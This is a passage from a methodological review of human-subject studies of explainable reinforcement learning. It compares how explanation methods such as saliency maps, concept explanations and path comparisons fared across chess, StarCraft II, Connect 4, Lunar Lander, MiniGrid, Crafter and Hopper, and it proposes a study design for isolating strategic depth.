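To judge how important a piece is to a move, SARFA removes it from the board and asks the chess program to value the available moves again. The piece should matter if its removal makes the chosen move much less attractive relative to the others. It should matter less if its removal also changes how those other moves compare with each other. The saliency score is

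S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp),

where Δp is the fall in the relative value of the chosen move. K is 1 when the comparison among the other moves does not change, and approaches 0 as it changes more. For example, if Δp is 0.4, the score is 0.53 when K is 0.8 but only 0.16 when K is 0.1.

Forty players with Elo ratings of 1,600 to 2,000 worked on 15 puzzles, either without a map or with one of three kinds of map. The puzzles had an average difficulty rating of 1,800, in the middle of the players' range. Much weaker players might have failed with any map, and much stronger ones might not have needed help.

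| Saliency map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| SARFA | 72% | 67 seconds |
| None | 57% | 78 seconds |
| Older method based on the whole policy or position | 41% | 71 seconds |
| Older method based on the value of the chosen move | 25% | 102 seconds |

Players did worse with either older kind of saliency map than with no map. SARFA's maps beat the older kinds by at least 31 points but beat no map by 15, so Puri and colleagues would have overstated SARFA's benefit if they had compared only the three kinds of map. The paper's text describes the last method in the table as marginally better than no map, but players were less accurate with it.

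The experiment tests whether a map helps people find a good move, not whether it helps them understand an agent. The maps explained moves by Stockfish, which did not learn chess by reinforcement learning. A map of the pieces involved in the right move can hint at that move even if the player learns nothing general about Stockfish. To test whether people understand the program better, researchers could show them maps for some positions and then ask them to predict its moves in new positions without maps.

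*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 study by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, came closer to testing what people can learn from an agent. It used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Four top grandmasters tried positions that illustrated concepts extracted from the program, studied its choices and then tried new positions, and all four improved. Very few people could take part in such a study, and four participants are too few to compare several kinds of explanation usefully.

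### The cost of depth

The table shows how the practical demands varied across five of these studies.

| Study | Participants | Time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full StarCraft II match | 20 experienced players | 21 to 61 minutes, plus an interview | None |
| StarCraft II with four actions | 120 crowd workers | About 40 minutes | The agent's next action |
| Three StarCraft II scenarios | 90 crowd workers | About 50 minutes | The agent's next action, or the participant's best one |
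| Tug-of-War on paper | 11 students who knew strategy games | Up to two hours | None |
| Chess puzzles | 40 rated players | About 1 to 2 minutes per puzzle | The solution to the puzzle |

In the interactive Tug-of-War study, participants spent up to ten minutes on each decision, predicting, reading and answering questions. The study covered only seven decisions. At ten minutes each, all 37 rounds of the game would have taken more than six hours. Selecting decisions makes the study manageable, but it may leave out earlier choices that led to the selected ones.

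The two largest studies could use crowd workers because the researchers had made StarCraft II much simpler. Deeper tasks need participants who already know the game. Even in a deep game, researchers can check participants' predictions of the agent's next action against what it did. But knowing the next action does not establish whether it was wise or why the agent chose it.

Simplified strategy games are a reasonable compromise if they keep the kind of decision being explained. Tug-of-War keeps the choice between spending now and investing for later, and the need to anticipate an opponent, so it is much better than a gridworld for testing explanations of those decisions. The StarCraft II scenario with four actions keeps the choice of what order to build things in, but its agent was so predictable that good results there are weak evidence that the explanation method would work for a difficult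 strategy.

Tug-of-War and MicroRTS leave out most of what participants in the full-match study struggled to follow. Tug-of-War has no scouting, no large map and no units to control during a fight. It also pauses for a decision each round, so people do not have to choose between watching a battle and noticing a new base. MicroRTS keeps the map and the fighting units but lets both players see the whole board. An explanation that works in either game would need another test before researchers could recommend it for an agent that must act on old or incomplete information about its enemy.

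## Comparisons of the same explanation method across environments

The most direct evidence that an environment can change a study's conclusion comes from studies that test one explanation method in several environments. In some cases, the method helped people in one game but not in another.

### Concepts in Connect 4 and Lunar Lander

*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) explains an agent's moves with concepts. A concept has to come from human knowledge of the game, relate to the game's goal and apply in many situations. In chess, "king safety" qualifies but the position of one knight does not. A trained program finds the concepts that fit a move and puts them into a sentence template. In Connect 4, where players drop pieces into columns and try to get four in a row, the explanation might be that a piece in column 4 controls the centre and makes three in a row.

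The researchers tested these explanations on 75 crowd workers in Connect 4 and 105 in Lunar Lander, all novices at the game, in groups of 15. Participants played two practice games and three scored ones. They then watched a trained agent play, with whatever explanation their group received, and played three more scored games. The score was the average reward per action, and the table shows how much it changed after they watched the agent.

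| Explanation | Connect 4 | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.039 | −0.051 |
| Action only | −0.041 | −0.049 |
| Action and its value | −0.104 | −0.067 |
| Concepts | 0.215 | −0.043 |
| Concepts, filtered | Not tested | 0.034 |
| Concepts, grouped over time | Not tested | 0.100 |
| Concepts, filtered and grouped | Not tested | 0.156 |

In Connect 4, people who received concepts improved significantly more than those who received no explanation (p < 0.05). In Lunar Lander, the same kind of explanation made almost no difference. Only the version with both filtering and grouping was significantly better than no explanation, and it was significantly better than plain concepts too (p < 0.05 for both).

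Das and colleagues attribute this to the pace of the game. A Connect 4 player makes one decision per turn, while the lander acts in rapid succession, and "reduces speed to avoid crashing" is a valid reason for nearly every action until it lands. In their training data, 99.7 per cent of the 323,507 recorded steps in Lunar Lander had the same three concepts (moving closer to the centre, slowing down and reducing tilt). These concepts appeared whether the agent fired the main engine, fired a side engine or did nothing, so they could hardly teach anyone when to take which action. In Connect 4, about half of the recorded moves had no strategic concept, and the rest were spread over eight combinations, such as blocking a win while taking the centre.

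Filtering removes concepts that are true but unimportant at that moment. For example, horizontal position appears in the explanation only when the lander has drifted more than 0.15 units from the centre, a threshold an expert chose by studying the agent's flights. Grouping combines repeated explanations, so participants read that the agent will alternate between the left and right engines for the next four steps to reduce tilt, instead of reading four similar sentences.

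A researcher who tried plain concepts only in Lunar Lander would have rejected them, and one who tried them only in Connect 4 would have seen no need for filtering or grouping. In both games, however, telling people the value of the agent's action was no better than telling them nothing.

A significant result in one game and a non-significant result in another do not prove that the effect differs between them. The two games also score play on different scales, so a fairer comparison divides each gain by the standard deviation of the scores. On this measure, plain concepts improved play over no explanation by about 1.2 standard deviations in Connect 4 and 0.04 in Lunar Lander. With 15 people per group, a rough 95 per cent interval for the difference between these gains runs from 0.1 to 2.2 standard deviations. The effect therefore probably differs between the games, but the difference could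 be very small or very large.

Asking participants whether their play had improved would not have revealed the difference, because in both games people in every group, including those who received no explanation, tended to agree that it had.

### From MiniGrid to Crafter

Alabdulkarim and colleagues explain an agent's behavior by comparing its path with the one the user expected. They tested these explanations in two environments and published both studies in a 2025 journal version of their paper.

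In MiniGrid, 81 people predicted whether an agent would go up or down on its way to a green square. Some coloured shapes were dangerous to the agent, but participants did not know which. Their first prediction was always wrong, because the researchers chose the dangerous shape after each person answered. Participants then saw the agent's choice, and three of the four groups also received an explanation. For example, they might be told that going down would take the agent past the dangerous blue obstacles and that going up feels safer. All four groups then made predictions for two new layouts in which the same shape was dangerous.

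The second study used Crafter, a survival game in which the agent had to gather materials and build tools to reach a diamond. Crafter had 15 tracked sources of reward, compared with two in MiniGrid. Because Crafter resembles Minecraft, which the 96 participants might have known, the researchers replaced the pictures of objects and creatures with unrelated ones.

| Explanation | MiniGrid: both predictions correct | Crafter: prediction correct |
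|---|---|---|
| Comparison of paths | 86% | 72% |
| Values of the two options | 67% | 28% |
| Heatmap of the value of each square | 63% | Not tested |
| None | 55% | 34% |

The comparison of paths did best in both environments. In MiniGrid, it was significantly better than no explanation but not significantly better than the values or the heatmap. In Crafter, it was significantly better than both alternatives. A ceiling effect may have limited the differences in MiniGrid, where people who saw only values already got 81 per cent of each prediction right. CausalXRL's machine scores also showed larger gains in more complex games.

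However, the explanation changed between the studies. In MiniGrid it summarised the whole path, but because Crafter has so many sources of reward, there it listed the strongest influences on the action and the next few steps. Alabdulkarim and colleagues also dropped the heatmap for Crafter, because the agent may cross the same square several times for different purposes, which a single value per square cannot show.

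The Crafter test may also have been easier to pass by taking answers directly from the explanation. The explanation listed what the agent would prioritise next, and participants then predicted a follow-up action. In another task, they ranked the influences on the agent, some of which the explanation had just named. The researchers argue that the explanations cannot simply have given the answers away, because many participants added their own reasoning. Still, 41 of the 96 answers in that group relied on the explanation alone, and one person who answered everything correctly complained of not knowing the agent's goal. The MiniGrid test was stricter in this respect because participants had to apply what they had learned about a dangerous shape to a new layout.

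Other measures followed different patterns. In MiniGrid, participants found the comparison of paths significantly more understandable than either values or heatmaps, but in Crafter their ratings did not differ significantly. The researchers also tested fidelity in two ways. When they combined the models for the separate sources of reward, the combination chose the agent's action about 72 per cent of the time in MiniGrid and 73 per cent in Crafter. A classifier trained to predict the action from the same models scored 76 per cent in MiniGrid but 61 per cent in Crafter. The first measure suggests that the method is about as faithful in Crafter as in MiniGrid, and the second that it is noticeably less faithful, though the lower score may partly reflect that the classifier had to choose among 11 actions in Crafter.

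### One game with three sets of rules

In *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction*, Raymond, Gunes and Prorok (2019) varied the difficulty of a single game. Their agents follow written rules about right of way instead of being trained by reinforcement learning. When two agents want the same square, they settle the conflict by exchanging arguments based on those rules. For example, a higher-ranking agent can cite its rank, but an agent on a task wins by citing a rule that puts tasked agents first regardless of rank.

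Participants guided a figure across a grid shared with eight agents. They started with 50 units of fuel and lost one for each move or wait, five for each collision and one for every ten seconds. Their score was the fuel left at the end. To do well, they had to work out quickly which agents would give way.

The 35 participants each played one version of the game, once with explanations and once without, in alternating order. Each explanation was a short hint that gave the winning argument in a conflict and one losing argument. Participants could have worked out everything in the hints from the rule sheet and the screen. The map and the rest of the agents' behaviour stayed the same in all three versions, and exactly four of the eight agents always had right of way over the participant.

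| Version | Rules | Participants | Opinions of the hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 11 | 6 found them not useful |
| Medium | 4 | 12 | 4 found them not useful, 5 used them to check their own reasoning |
| Hard | 9 | 12 | 9 found them very useful and mainly relied on them |

The hints improved scores significantly more in the hard version than in the easy one (p = 0.0004) or the medium one (p = 0.015). People scored higher with hints in the hard version (p = 0.019) but lower with them in the easy version (p = 0.03). Hints may have lowered scores in the easy version because reading them takes time, which uses fuel, and most people can apply two rules in their heads.

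This is the clearest case of difficulty changing the answer, because so little else changed. But the groups were small, and Raymond and colleagues used one-sided tests, which reach significance more easily in the expected direction. A hint also practically tells the player who has priority. The experiment therefore measured whether people benefit from help with a decision, not whether they understand an agent well enough to predict it unaided.

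The hard version also isn't strategically deeper in any obvious way. It has more rules to remember and compare, but nine right-of-way rules don't require more planning ahead than two rules do. The study varied the challenge for the human player but did not test what would happen if strategic depth increased.

### A reproduction in five environments

In 2023, Deshmukh and colleagues proposed explaining an agent's decision by identifying the training data behind it. Their method is for agents that learn from recorded play, and it works as follows:

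1. Sort the recorded stretches of play, called trajectories, into clusters of similar ones.
2. Train a new agent without each cluster in turn.
3. Check which of the new agents would act differently in the state of interest.
4. Attribute the original decision to one of the clusters whose removal changed it.

Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tried to reproduce the original results in the same three environments: a seven-by-seven gridworld, the Atari game Seaquest, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They also added Breakout and Q*Bert, an Atari game about hopping around a pyramid of cubes.

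One of the original claims was that an agent trained on all the data predicts at least as much reward from the start of the game as an agent trained without one of the clusters. The table shows these predicted rewards.

| Environment | All data | One cluster removed | Removals that lowered the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.307 | 0.287 to 0.305 | 10 of 10 |
| Seaquest | 3.569 | 2.010 to 3.537 | 8 of 8 |
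| Breakout | 0.812 | 0.764 to 0.811 | 5 of 5 |
| Q*Bert | 1.075 | 0.962 to 1.118 | 3 of 5 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.362 | 3.296 to 3.528 | 3 of 10 |

The claim held in the gridworld, Seaquest and Breakout but failed in Q*Bert and HalfCheetah. The Q*Bert result is especially problematic because the method attributed 93 per cent of decisions to a single cluster, and removing that cluster raised the expected reward more than removing any other.

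These failures may be due more to training than to the games. Deshmukh and colleagues had shared code only for the gridworld, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote the rest from scratch. The original paper described training agents "until saturation" but didn't define the term. With limited computing power, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained their Seaquest and HalfCheetah agents for ten rounds of 100 steps each. The values are the agents' own estimates, and after so little training, small differences between them could be noise.

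In Seaquest, the claim held but the values differed from the original ones. The researchers suggest several reasons, including their shorter training, a newer version of the game with more available actions, and uncertainty about the difficulty setting. Games with the same title can thus differ in their available actions and typical length of play.

The environment also limited what the reproduction team could check. Deshmukh and colleagues claimed that each cluster represents a recognisable kind of behaviour. In the gridworld, the team confirmed three kinds: reaching the goal in the top right corner, travelling to the goal from the middle, and falling into lava. A simple program could detect these from the starting square, the route and the final reward. In Seaquest, the team could confirm only one of three behaviours, refilling the oxygen tank. In HalfCheetah, they could not interpret any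 of the clusters because the states were too complicated.

Finally, Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the human study, but only in the gridworld and with two states. Twenty people, twice as many as in the original study, chose which of four trajectories best explained an action. About 72.5 per cent of the answers were right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, since two of the four options counted as correct. The researchers considered the sample too small to support the original claim that people can identify the relevant trajectories. Most of the participants had also studied mathematics, computer science or engineering.

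### Two versions of the same robot

Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) made a similar comparison in *Can we hop in general?*, but of learning algorithms rather than explanation methods. They tested four algorithms on two popular versions of Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling.

| Feature | OpenAI Gym version | DeepMind Control version |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Three controllable joints | One more body part and joint |
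| Reward per step | Bonuses for staying upright and moving forward, minus a small cost for effort | Always between 0 and 1 |
| After a fall | The episode ends | The episode continues, up to 1,000 steps |

The algorithm SAC solved the Gym version of Hopper but performed poorly in the DeepMind version. MBPO and ALM, two algorithms that learn a model of the environment, did as well as SAC or better in the Gym version but earned no reward in the DeepMind version. A researcher would therefore rank the three algorithms differently depending on which version they used.

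To check whether ending episodes after a fall caused the difference, Voelcker and colleagues also ran the Gym version without that rule. MBPO then struggled, but SAC and ALM did about as well as before, so the rule explains at most part of the difference. Most comparisons of explanations lack this simple control.

The fourth algorithm, DIAYN, learns a set of distinct behaviours without any reward. Earlier researchers had seen it learn a variety of dynamic movements in the Gym version. In the DeepMind version, the robot mostly moved straight into a fixed pose and stayed there, since still poses are easy to tell apart and falling over does not end the episode. Testing an explanation method on these two agents would mean explaining quite different behaviour, even though both studies could call the environment "Hopper".

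### Too many differences at once

Causes are similarly hard to identify in the studies of people. The table lists some differences between the environments in the two studies of trained agents.

| Feature | Connect 4 | Lunar Lander | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts or sources of reward | 5 | 8 | 2 | 15 |
| Explanation covers | One move | One step, or a group of steps | Whole path | Next few steps |
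| Explained play before the final test | 3 games | 1 game | 2 short episodes | 1 scenario |
| Participant's task | Play | Play | Predict | Predict and rank |
| People per group | 15 | 15 | 19 to 21 | 32 |

Any of these differences could have affected the results. For example, participants watched three explained games of Connect 4 but only one of Lunar Lander, so the Connect 4 players may have learned more because they saw more varied situations. Connect 4 also has an opponent, and Das and colleagues had to choose the reward for each Connect 4 concept themselves, whereas Lunar Lander came with an established reward function.

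Pace is still a more convincing reason than most, because reducing the repetition in Lunar Lander made the explanations more useful while the game stayed the same. Researchers could test this further by changing the pace itself, for instance by letting the lander choose a new action only once every ten steps. If plain concepts then started to help, pace would be the likely cause.

The results also don't support a general rule that explanations work worse in harder games. In Connect 4, where players have to anticipate an opponent, plain concepts helped. The comparison of paths had a larger advantage in Crafter than in MiniGrid, and in the right-of-way game the hints helped most under the longest set of rules. The environments were complex for different reasons, including fast actions, many sources of reward and many rules. If a study reports only that one environment was more complex than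 another, readers can't tell which of these mattered.

Results can also vary within an environment. In Ms Pac-Man, for example, accuracy depended on the agent's goal. If a study uses one agent and a few situations from each game, an apparent difference between the games may be due to the agents or situations chosen. Testing several agents and many situations in each game would help separate these effects.

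These comparisons are therefore good evidence that a finding may not carry over to another environment, but much weaker evidence of why. None of them isolates the effect of strategic depth.

### A design that would isolate depth

Raymond and colleagues' experiment is a good starting point because it used the same game and interface throughout and varied only the rules, in graded steps. To study depth, a researcher would need rules that reward longer planning without giving people more to memorise or more choices to consider.

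Tug-of-War, the simplified StarCraft II game, could be adapted for this. In the normal game, a pylon adds to a player's income in every later round. A researcher could create three versions in which a pylon adds income for one round, for five rounds or for the rest of the game. The versions would differ only in the value of investing early, with the same screen, units, list of purchases and number of rules.

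The experiment could then proceed as follows:

1. Measure the depth of each version. Train agents of graded skill, have them play one another, and count how many steps of a 75 per cent win rate separate the weakest from the strongest. If the three ladders are equally long, the rule has not changed the depth and the researcher needs a different one.
2. Choose two agents for each version: the strongest one, and one that is a fixed number of steps above random play. Comparing them shows whether an effect comes from the game or from the skill of the agent.
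3. Run a short trial without explanations, and choose situations in which people predict the agent about equally well in every version. Otherwise a ceiling in the shallow game could look like an effect of depth.
4. Randomly assign participants to a version and to receive either explanations or none. Give everyone the same teaching time, and keep the explanations similar in form and length.
5. Test everyone on new situations with no explanation on the screen, so that nobody can simply read off the answer.

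The important result is how much the benefit of explanations changes with depth:

change = (E_deep − N_deep) − (E_shallow − N_shallow),

where E is the average score with explanations and N the average score without them. Suppose that people without explanations predict 55 per cent of actions correctly in both the shallow and the deep version. If explanations raise this to 65 per cent in the shallow version and 80 per cent in the deep one, the change is 25 − 10 = 15 points.

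Such a study needs far more people than the existing ones had. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 31.4 / d²

people, where d is the size of the change in standard deviations. A change of half a standard deviation requires about 126 people per group. For the three versions, each with and without explanations, that comes to 756 people for a single agent per version. Using both agents would double it. Researchers could reduce the number by having each person play with and without explanations, as Raymond and colleagues did, but people may remember what they learned from the explanations when they play without them.

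Keeping the explanations equally long could also put the deep version at a disadvantage, because a ten-round plan may need a longer explanation than a purchase that pays off immediately. A researcher could add a group that receives explanations as long as the plan requires. If only that group benefits in the deep version, the length limit was the problem. The researcher would then need to repeat the whole experiment in a different kind of game, such as a board game, because the effect of delaying income in Tug-of-War might be specific to economic decisions.
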